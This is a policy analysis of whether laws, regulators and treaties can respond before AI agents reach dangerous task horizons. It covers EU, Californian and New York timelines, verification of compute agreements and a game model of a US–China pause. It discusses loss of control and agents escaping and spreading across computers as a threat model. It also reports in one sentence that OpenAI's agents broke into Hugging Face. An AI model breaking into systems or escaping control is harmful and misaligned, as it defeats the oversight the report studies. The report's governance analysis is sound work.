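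Casper and colleagues propose that the first AI rules should aim to produce evidence. If governments postpone transparency rules until they have proof of harm, they may never collect the information that would show whether the harm exists. This proposal seems to me only partly at odds with calls for evidence-based policy. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote one prominent call, demand a high standard of proof only for "highly committal policy", and a duty to report test results commits a government to much less than a ban does.

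### Does it pay to wait?

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that a government can gain by leaving the pacing gap open for a while. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company unsure about demand for a product can delay building a factory, and the option to wait is worth money because the company may learn that it does not need the factory. Similarly, a regulator can act now or wait until it sees where the problems are.

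An invented example shows how much waiting can save. A rule would cost $2 billion. There is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful and will do $10 billion of damage without the rule. In a year, everyone will know whether it is harmful. Passing the rule now costs $2 billion for certain. Waiting costs that much only if the rule turns out to be needed, which averages $0.6 billion, so it saves $1.4 billion on average.

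This assumes that a rule passed after waiting always arrives in time. If the technology is harmful and q is the chance that the rule then comes too late, the average cost of waiting in billions of dollars is:

0.3 × (10q + 2(1 − q))

Waiting is the worse choice only when q, the chance of acting too late, is above about 58%, so even a rather slow government could reasonably wait. If the possible damage is $100 billion, however, that threshold falls to about 5%. A government has to be surer that it can act in time when a late rule would allow more damage.

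Rinehart's argument is reasonable for many effects of AI, such as a biased hiring tool, because later rules can still prevent most of the damage. It is much weaker for a loss of control. At the latest pace, the task horizon grows from a work-week to a work-month in a little over seven months, and a two-month measurement lag cuts the warning to about five months. A government that waits for the signal therefore has a substantial chance of acting too late, and it may have to learn from the disaster itself.

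Waiting also helps little if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which is a good reason to want the evidence-gathering rules that Casper and colleagues propose. A government can still change course after acting if it passes an inexpensive rule that it can easily repeal. Rinehart mainly criticizes hurried laws in individual American states, and he thinks the federal government should handle speculative risks.

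### Does existing law already cover the harm?

Rinehart also denies that waiting would leave AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other federal documents that bear on AI in the United States, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. A law against fraud applies whatever tool the fraudster uses. Such general laws may also last longer than rules written for a single technology, which Margan warns can leave gaps and soon go out of date.

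The record of environmental regulation gives this argument some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA article that draws on about forty years of experience, finds that most of the big successes involved familiar kinds of harm. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but chemists already understand the pollutants that come out of it. If a criminal uses an AI agent to steal money, the harm is also familiar, and the police know what crime to investigate.

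Responsibility is less clear when an agent causes harm that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may be split among the model's developer, the company that built a product on it, the company that deployed it and the user. They are unsure whether existing liability law can handle such cases, especially as agents work with less supervision.

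Liability also works mainly after harm has occurred, and if an AI system has escaped human control, a court order against its developer will not restore that control. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand, but no company can pay more than it owns. A firm worth $100 billion has as much to lose from a $100 billion accident as from one ten times worse.

### Can regulators catch up later?

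Late attempts to control a technology can succeed despite Collingridge's dilemma. The UCLA article argues that experience refutes only the dilemma's most extreme form. Governments made manufacturers clean up their cars, but only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Civil aviation and nuclear power became much safer than many people had feared, although engineers could not calculate every way such complex systems might fail. Designers built in several layers of protection, a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment, and nearly everyone accepted that the dangers needed strict control.

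Frontier AI has one of these advantages, since only a few developers train the most capable models, but it lacks stable designs. Aviation and nuclear engineers learned from years of experience with theirs, including many small failures. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so some of what people learn about one model may not apply to the next.

Entrenchment also depends on how a company releases a model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now support services in healthcare, finance and education, so fixing a fault after deployment can disrupt all of those services. A developer can change or withdraw a model that it runs itself, but it cannot recall one after publishing the weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone may have kept a copy.

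Late control works only if the damage can still be repaired by then. The UCLA article says that catching up on pollution works where nature can recover and does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control". If that happened, Collingridge's description of late control as costly and slow would be too optimistic.

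His other premise, that people know too little early on, is only partly true of these agents. Governments can use the horizon trend to estimate how capable agents will be in a year, which is more than anyone knew about cars in 1900. The trend doesn't show how capable an agent must be to be dangerous, or whether an agent at that level would try to escape. An escape also might not be permanent. If engineers could find and delete every copy, the cleanup might be expensive but possible, and there would still be some reason to wait.

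Nobody can count on that in advance, so Collingridge's advice is most useful for decisions made before an escape is possible. A company can give an agent access to a few systems and revoke it later, but publishing the agent's weights is permanent. A government can pass a reporting rule and repeal it if it proves useless. Repeal may be slow, because bad rules also gain defenders, but the people affected can still demand it.

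## How long do legislatures and regulators take?

Even a modest reporting rule has to get through a legislature or an agency before anyone must obey it. After someone proposes a law, the legislature adopts it, it enters into force, and its duties start to apply, often after a transition period. Penalties may come later still. Response time runs until a measure works, so it usually extends past the date of the vote.

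At the latest pace, the trend gives about 5 months of warning before AI reaches a work-month task horizon and 18 months before it reaches a work-year horizon. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the warning times are 12 and 38 months.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has an unusually complete public record. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD* (the EU's legal record of the bill), and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* (a copy of the article that sets the Act's starting dates).

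| Step | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 20 |
| Parliament agrees its position | 14 June 2023 | 26 |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Council gives final approval | 21 May 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
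| Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Most remaining rules apply and enforcement starts | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The process began before the date in the first row. EU leaders asked the Commission in October 2020 for a clear definition of high-risk AI, so drafting took at least six months before anyone outside the Commission had a text to debate.

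After the proposal, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament each had to agree on a position. They worked at the same time, so the length of this stage depended on the slower of the two. It took 26 months, or two-thirds of the time between proposal and entry into force. Three advisory opinions, including one from the European Central Bank, also arrived between September and December 2021.

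The bargaining between the two chambers was quicker, taking less than six months. According to a progress note by the European Parliament (2023), negotiators met in June, July, September and October 2023 and reached a deal in December after three days of almost continuous talks. The formalities then took nearly eight months. Parliament voted in March 2024 and the Council in May, the two presidents signed in June, the text appeared in the EU's official journal in July, and the act entered into force twenty days later.

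For frontier models, the fairer starting point is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which gave the EU something to react to. Six days later, the Council settled its position on a bill designed for narrower systems. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to Verfassungsblog. Developers of frontier models had no duties under the act until 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the article on fines for them started to apply at 44 months.

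In March 2023 the best model on METR's chart had a horizon of about 4 minutes. When the duties began in August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes. The horizon had grown more than fiftyfold while the EU was reacting, and the EU had a head start because a bill was already halfway through the legislative process. A response this slow would arrive in time in only one of the four cases above, where the danger level is a work-year and horizons go back to doubling every seven months.

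### Why did the EU delay its own rules?

In November 2025, before most of the act applied, the Commission proposed to change it. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) became law in about eight months. The stages were the same as before:

| Stage | AI Act | AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal until both chambers have a position | 26 months | 4 months |
| Positions to deal | 6 months | 6 weeks |
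| Deal to entry into force | 8 months | 3 months |
| Total | 39 months | 8 months |

The Omnibus probably passed quickly mainly because of a deadline. Without the change, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's alert, gives the date of entry into force as 27 July, six days earlier. A text adopted by the European Parliament (2026) is dated 16 June, the Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force three days after publication rather than twenty. The content also helped, because the Omnibus amended a law whose main principles the chambers had already fought over, and companies seldom oppose being given more time, as much of it did.

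The CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, a think-tank analysis from before the proposal, predicted that the AI Act would be difficult to amend. Judging by the record of 2026, that was too pessimistic about speed, since the EU amended the Act in eight months. But those amendments mainly postponed and softened duties, and a proposal to add heavy ones might meet far more resistance.

The reasons for the postponement are more worrying than the postponement itself. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official name, European Union lawmakers blame delays in the technical standards that would show companies how to comply and in the national arrangements for supervising companies and checking their systems. Lawmakers had originally allowed two years from the AI Act's entry into force for stand-alone systems and three for systems built into products. They then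 added 16 months to the first deadline and a year to the second.

Those periods now look optimistic, because the international standard Meserole complained about took four to five years. A legislature can quickly write a general requirement such as "manage the risks", but engineers need to know which tests to run and what result counts as a pass.

The postponed rules mostly cover uses such as software that helps police assess whether someone will reoffend. They are not the EU's main answer to loss of control, and the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models. But a law requiring developers to keep their agents under control would run into the same problem, because after parliament passed it, somebody would still have to define adequate control well enough for an inspector to check it.

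### One ban that moved quickly

The Omnibus also contains a better example of a fast reaction, a new ban on AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban during negotiations and agreed the text on 7 May 2026. It applies from 2 December, about seven months after the agreement and a little over a year after the Omnibus was proposed.

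This was possible partly because a bill was already moving and had to pass by a set date. The AI Act also already had a list of prohibited practices, so the new ban could be added to it without creating a new institution. Finally, the harm was already visible, so legislators didn't have to forecast it. The preamble describes widespread use of "nudification" apps and an urgent need for an explicit ban.

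The ban still took some work to write. It covers systems made to produce such images and systems that foreseeably produce them because their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. A long paragraph in the preamble explains which precautions count, from filtering training data to classifying outputs, and covers exceptions such as medical images. Yet everyone can recognise this harm when they see it. For loss of control, lawmakers would have to describe a failure that has not happened, in systems that developers are still changing.

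If the EU could repeat this pace for frontier agents, a ban would take about a year. At the latest doubling time, it would arrive some months before agents reached a danger level of a work-year. If the danger level were a work-month, the ban would take more than twice as long as the warning available.

### California and New York

American states have smaller legislatures and move faster once they agree, but California's first attempt, SB 1047, ended in a veto after nearly eight months. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, both chambers had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

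Newsom asked three academics for advice the same month. Their working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 18 March 2025 and the final version in June. The report recommends more transparency from developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Gathering and reviewing the evidence took nine months. The group lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the most capable models of March 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 was the leading model.

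The second attempt, SB 53, succeeded. Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

Someone worried about frontier models in February 2024 waited 23 months for a California law to take effect. SB 53 itself took only a year from introduction to effect, about as long as the EU's quick ban, but an earlier bill had failed. Response time runs from the signal, so a list of successful bills can understate it by leaving out failed ones. California reached agreement partly by requiring less than the failed bill would have, since publishing a safety plan is a lighter duty than meeting a safety standard.

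New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to have safety plans and report incidents. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it about three months later, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it six months after that, in December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after she signed it. At the latest pace, the task horizon grows tenfold during that year.

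Bommasani and colleagues found that Illinois was considering a bill with similar aims in mid-2025, and that legislators in a large majority of states had introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. A government that wants to move fast can therefore copy existing drafts, which should shorten the first stage but won't prevent vetoes or shorten transitions.

At the federal level, President Biden addressed frontier models through an executive order, which is much faster than a statute because it doesn't need Congress. Executive orders are also easy to undo, and a measure that is undone before the danger arrives does not count as a response. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues were describing Biden's order as rescinded.

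### How a US agency makes a rule

Legislatures often leave the details to a regulator. A regulator that already has the power to make rules can skip the legislative stage, but in the United States this saves less time than one might expect.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes the usual procedure in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009):

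1. Staff identify a problem, gather information and ask their managers for permission to start. Officials told GAO that this can be a major part of the work and has no fixed length.
2. The agency drafts a rule and analyses its costs, benefits and effects on small businesses. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews it. The agency then publishes the proposal.
3. The public comments. The agency answers the comments, revises the rule and its analyses, sends a significant rule to the White House again, and publishes the final version.

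In notice-and-comment rulemaking, each White House review may take up to 90 days. Two full-length reviews take six months, during which the agency mostly waits. That alone is a month longer than the warning before AI reaches a task horizon of one work-month, if horizons keep growing at the latest pace.

Opponents can then challenge the rule in court. Judges may strike it down if they find it arbitrary or poorly reasoned, so agencies write long justifications in advance.

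Measured durations vary a lot, but none of the averages is short:

| Rules | Average time from start to final rule |
|---|---|
| Economically significant rules, all agencies | 2.5 years |
| Economically significant rules, Environmental Protection Agency | almost 4 years |
| 16 significant rules from four agencies, 2006–2008 | about 4 years |
| 58 workplace-safety standards, 1981–2010 | 7 years 9 months |

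The first two figures come from a study by Public Citizen, a consumer group, which Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarises. Both measure the time from a rule's first appearance on the government's agenda. The average rose to more than four years when an agency first published an early notice asking for views. Legal Planet points out that this doesn't show whether the notice slows rulemaking or agencies use it for the hardest rules.

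The third figure, from GAO's 2009 study, is weak evidence for an average because GAO looked at only 16 rules and warns that they do not represent all rules or agencies. The range, from about one year to nearly 14, is more informative. Food and drug officials said that even a straightforward rule might take three and a half to four years.

The Department of Transportation took just over five years to finish a rule on air tour safety, but less than two to finish its requirements for human space flight. GAO does not explain the difference. A plausible guess is that air tours were an established business with many operators who would have to change their practices, while hardly anyone was selling trips to space. If so, frontier AI resembles both, with few companies, like space flight, and customers who already rely on the product, like air tours.

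### Why workplace-safety rules take almost eight years

The longest average comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 significant standards that OSHA finished in a thirty-year period. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolding, took 19 years.

OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue a standard, and more than half of that time passed before it published a proposal. Courts require OSHA to show that each standard is technically possible and affordable for every affected industry, so its staff have to find out how each industry uses a chemical or a machine. They usually visit workplaces only where the employer agrees, and designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. After publishing the proposal, OSHA holds public hearings, where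 a judge presides and the two sides may question each other's witnesses.

Officials told GAO that work on several standards slowed when OSHA's leaders turned their attention to another one. Court defeats also had a lasting effect. After judges ruled against OSHA twice over benzene, the agency took seven years to issue a permanent standard.

OSHA took an average of 70 months to set a standard in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. There is no sign that the process got faster with practice.

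These averages probably understate the response time. GAO counted from the date OSHA announced that it was working on a standard, which leaves out any years when the hazard was known but work had not begun. GAO also counted only finished standards, so the averages exclude the silica dust rule, which OSHA had been working on since 1997 and still had not finished in 2012. GAO stopped counting when a standard was published, although employers may still have had time to comply after that.

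An AI regulator would have an easier job than OSHA in some respects. OSHA's standards can affect millions of workplaces, while a rule for frontier developers would affect a handful of companies, and a regulator could visit them all in a month. But the most useful evidence about frontier models is inside those companies, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed, so the regulator would need them to open their records. It would face trouble similar to OSHA's with voluntary visits.

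The Mine Safety and Health Administration knows more than OSHA when it starts writing a rule, because its inspectors go into every mine at least twice a year. Officials told GAO that what the inspectors learn there helps the agency write its rules. An AI regulator with regular access to developers would likewise start a new rule knowing much of what OSHA spends years finding out.

### What made the fast rules fast?

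Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months. The other 49 took an average of about 100 months, calculated from the overall average. For at least three of the nine, Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps, such as waiting for comments on a proposal.

Deadlines may not explain all of the difference, because Congress might set them for hazards that are already well understood or that have few defenders. But the difference fits the European experience, where the Omnibus had a firm deadline. Even with a deadline, a standard took more than four and a half years, which is longer than any of the four warning times.

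Regulators outside the White House's control can also be quicker. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, an independent agency whose rules skip White House review, told GAO that they finish some rules within six months of proposing them. That estimate excludes the time before the proposal.

OSHA completed its fastest standard, an update to its limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances, 15 months after starting work on it in 1987. A court then threw out all of it. OSHA's ergonomics standard took more than eight years, and Congress cancelled it, so working slowly does not guarantee that a standard will survive either. But an agency that leaves out analysis to save time gives its opponents an obvious argument in court. For AI rules, losing such a case could cause a delay longer than the time saved.

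Regulators can act faster when a general duty already covers the harm. American employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009 OSHA used this duty to cite a large retailer after holiday crowds crushed one of its workers to death, without first having to write a standard on crowds. GAO reports that OSHA relies on this kind of enforcement, and on educating employers, when a hazard is urgent. As of 2012, OSHA had last issued an emergency standard in 1983.

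A general duty works reasonably well for gradual or repeated harms. For example, one death leads to a citation, and other shops put up barriers before the next sale. But the first accident has to be small enough to learn from, and the hazard has to be one that people recognise. A general duty on frontier developers could apply to an agent with a longer task horizon than anyone had foreseen, without a new rule at every doubling. The regulator would still have to persuade a court that loss of control was a recognised hazard before it had happened.

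The EU now has part of this arrangement. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, so it can act on a breach without passing a new law. Noticing a breach, investigating it and reaching a decision could take months rather than years. But lawmakers settled those duties in late 2023, when the best agents could manage tasks of a few minutes. If an agent with a task horizon of weeks creates a danger the duties do not cover, the EU has to start again with a legislative proposal.

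## How long do treaties take to negotiate and verify?

A U.S. law does not bind a company that trains its models in China, and lawmakers often hesitate to restrain their own developers because they fear foreign rivals will pull ahead. A treaty could ease that fear by holding both sides to the same rule, but it takes more steps than a law. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then each ratifies it, usually with its parliament's consent. The treaty enters into force once enough countries have ratified it.

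The table counts months from the first formal negotiations.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Months to signature | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | December 1986 | 10 | 25 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | April 2022 | 29 | more than 44 |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty of 1963 | October 1958 | 57 | 59 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 154 | 205 |
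| WHO Pandemic Agreement | February 2022 | more than 46 | more than 46 |

The figures marked "more than" run to the end of 2025. By then the AI convention still lacked the five ratifications it needs. Countries had adopted the main text of the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after 39 months of talks, but could not yet sign it.

The horizon trend gives between 5 and 38 months of warning, depending on the doubling time and the danger level. Only the Montreal Protocol entered into force in under 38 months, and none of the five treaties did so in under 18. These counts leave out the years between the first warning and formal talks. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and the protocol entered into force more than fourteen years later.

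### Why were some treaties faster than others?

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had a narrow problem, because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and governments knew whose output they had to cut. Governments had also committed to share research in a 1985 framework treaty, and scientists largely agreed that CFCs could thin the ozone layer. The negotiators agreed on the protocol before scientists had proved what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The first version required only partial cuts, which members could tighten later without negotiating a new treaty.

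Negotiations on the nuclear test-ban treaty were slow until the parties dropped underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent more than four years on a ban covering all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspectors on the ground. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer the three governments limited the treaty to tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own equipment. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks. Only three countries had to ratify it, which took about two months.

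The narrower treaty did not ban underground tests, which continued for decades. A treaty that would ban them opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

Verification made the Chemical Weapons Convention slow to negotiate. Ordinary products such as pesticides use some of the same ingredients as chemical weapons, so a convincing ban had to let inspectors into private factories. The Soviet Union did not accept inspections at short notice until 1987. After signature, the treaty needed 65 ratifications and then another 180 days to take effect.

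Nearly 200 countries negotiated the Pandemic Agreement, and they disagreed over money. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of the vaccines that companies develop from virus samples those countries provide. Governments left that issue to an annex so they could adopt the rest, but no country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

The Council of Europe's AI convention took only 29 months from first meeting to signature, partly because it requires little that would need inspection. Each country decides how to apply it to private companies, and national defence is exempt. A treaty to stop developers from training more dangerous agents would need stricter terms and more inspection.

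An AI treaty would resemble the test ban in one helpful way, because the United States and China could agree on most of it between themselves. But inspections would be more like those for chemical weapons, because the chips used to train a dangerous agent are also used to answer customers' harmless questions. Scientists also agree less about the level of danger than they did about CFCs by 1986.

A crisis might speed up negotiations. The three powers signed the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite that crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that extreme threats can produce fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. But if the crisis is a first loss of control over AI, governments can't count on recovering from it.

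### How long would it take to build verification for AI?

Verification is how countries check that others are keeping an agreement. For AI, Baker and colleagues say inspectors must both confirm that owners are using known data centres as declared and make sure that nobody has hidden others. Most proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects made in a few factories, whereas software is easy to copy.

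The low-tech methods could start soonest. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that favours international limits on AI, describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks this could begin almost immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying, which also need little preparation. Nobody knows how well these last methods would work against a government that picks loyal staff for a secret project.

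Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. One proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip that compares the chip's memory with the job its owner has declared. If someone opens the case, the device destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They assume strong political support and that well-funded governments will try to cheat. They say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used.

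A design called the Glass Perimeter tries to avoid electronics that both sides would have to trust. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about a draft by Naci Cankaya, explains how it would work:

1. Everything that leaves a data centre passes through an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that gives the foreign verifier a copy of the light signal.
2. The verifier's computer, which stays inside the building, reduces each output to a short fingerprint. Only the fingerprints leave, so no secrets do.
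3. The verifier picks some outputs at random. In a sealed room, computers belonging to both sides run those jobs again and check that the results match the fingerprints and that the agreement allowed them.

A verifier needs to check only a small number of outputs, however large the data centre is. If a share p of the outputs break the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So after 300 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% sure that less than 1% of the outputs break the rules. *If you can't trust then verify* treats most of the remaining work as engineering, but Cankaya designed the system for finished models that answer users. Training is harder to check because it runs for long stretches without a clean output to compare.

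Estimates for a complete system are longer. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency
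- better algorithms quickly raise what a given number of chips can do
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work
- a treaty might have to cover even that secret work

If any of these proves wrong, verification should be easier. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of a proposed US–China agreement, gives only one to two years for developing the technology. This figure probably differs from five years because the groups have different expectations about how much verification will cover and how hard governments will try.

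Technical work on AI verification has only just begun. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are doing it, and calls that count optimistic. It recommends research programmes modelled on Project Vela, the American effort to detect nuclear tests. The US government started Vela in 1959, four years before there was a treaty to verify, and launched its first satellites a week after the test ban entered into force.

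At the latest pace, there would be about 18 months of warning before AI reaches a work-year horizon, less than the estimated time to design, test and install a single device. If the United States and China wanted an agreement within that time, they would have to rely on inspectors, informants and satellites. IFP warns that such an agreement would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is switched off, but not whether it is running only permitted research, so weak verification makes governments more likely to choose broad bans.

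Older treaties suggest how an AI inspectorate might combine visits with remote monitoring. AMC Insights (2026) finds that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as countries do when they inspect each other directly. The UN's nuclear inspectors, for example, leave cameras and seals in place at declared sites. An AI inspectorate could soon use cameras in the same way, and could add devices that read chips' activity as those devices become ready.

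### What have the United States and China agreed?

In September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, neither of which limits what anyone may build. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November.

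InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China AI incident channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed but that the countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

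The analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government must require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two governments must then agree how serious an incident has to be before one calls the other. He suggested that an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to call. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. IFP is still urging Congress, which legislates slowly, to pass rules on incident reporting, so the American half of the channel may also be delayed.

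In their last attempt, the United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold AI talks but did not meet until six months later, in Geneva, and achieved modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The new dialogue had a shorter gap before its next meeting, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results may be close to the most that current relations allow. Experts cited by VOA did not expect the talks to extend to governing AI in general.

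Still, a working channel could be useful during a loss of control. If an American agent spread to Chinese computers, a quick call might keep Beijing from mistaking the spread for an attack, and engineers on both sides could start deleting copies. But the channel would do little to stop either country from building such an agent.

### How long could a pause hold?

Suppose the two countries did agree to stop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower, and finds that the pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. His argument runs as follows:

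1. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first supply 81% of its progress. There is less to pick up as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.
2. Both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same.
3. Both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. A secret project could therefore work twice as fast if it started a year later.
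4. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two.
5. The leader has only that long to discover the cheating and respond. To keep the same chance of catching it in time, both countries have to pay for more monitoring, until the cost exceeds what they gain from the agreement.

To put a date on the last step, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the country that kept the agreement gets 0.6. If the other country detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own research, so both race and get 1.0.

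Let p be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating is then worth, on average:

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p)

This equals 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when p is about 32%. A higher chance of detection makes honesty the better choice.

If monitors detect a secret project at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. In Gan's model, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from cooperating and racing. So m cannot exceed about 0.056, and monitors need at least 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of finding the project.

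| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement can hold until month 18.9 at the latest, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

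### What would make the agreement last longer?

Gan changes his assumptions to see how far that date moves:

| Change | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it can never start |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
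| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | it can never start |

Matched safety research makes the agreement safer to keep. In the example, it cuts the risk of a catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. Countries then gain more from cooperating, so they are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring.

Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months. With cheaper monitoring, his game stops applying at month 31.8 because, after that, a side that cheated could not catch up before both sides were due to restart. The 31.8-month figure does not mean that cooperation fails at that point.

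Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. He assumes the payoffs and writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model also starts with an AI that has already automated machine-learning engineering, so its timeline in months cannot be converted into task horizons.

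The detection standard is weak as well. Under Gan's assumptions, a 32% chance of being caught makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and few governments would accept that. Cutting the success rate to 10% would require m to be 2.3 ÷ w. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the countries could afford this only if the catch-up time were at least 41 months. With the initial catch-up time of 12 months, monitoring would have to cost less than 30% of what he assumes.

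The agreement can hold for even less time when Gan replaces the risks he chose for the game with those his model produces. Racing from the start then leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat believable, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

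It is also unclear how much a successful cheat would gain. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still builds the most advanced AI first. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, as it might be if the follower could use it to attack.

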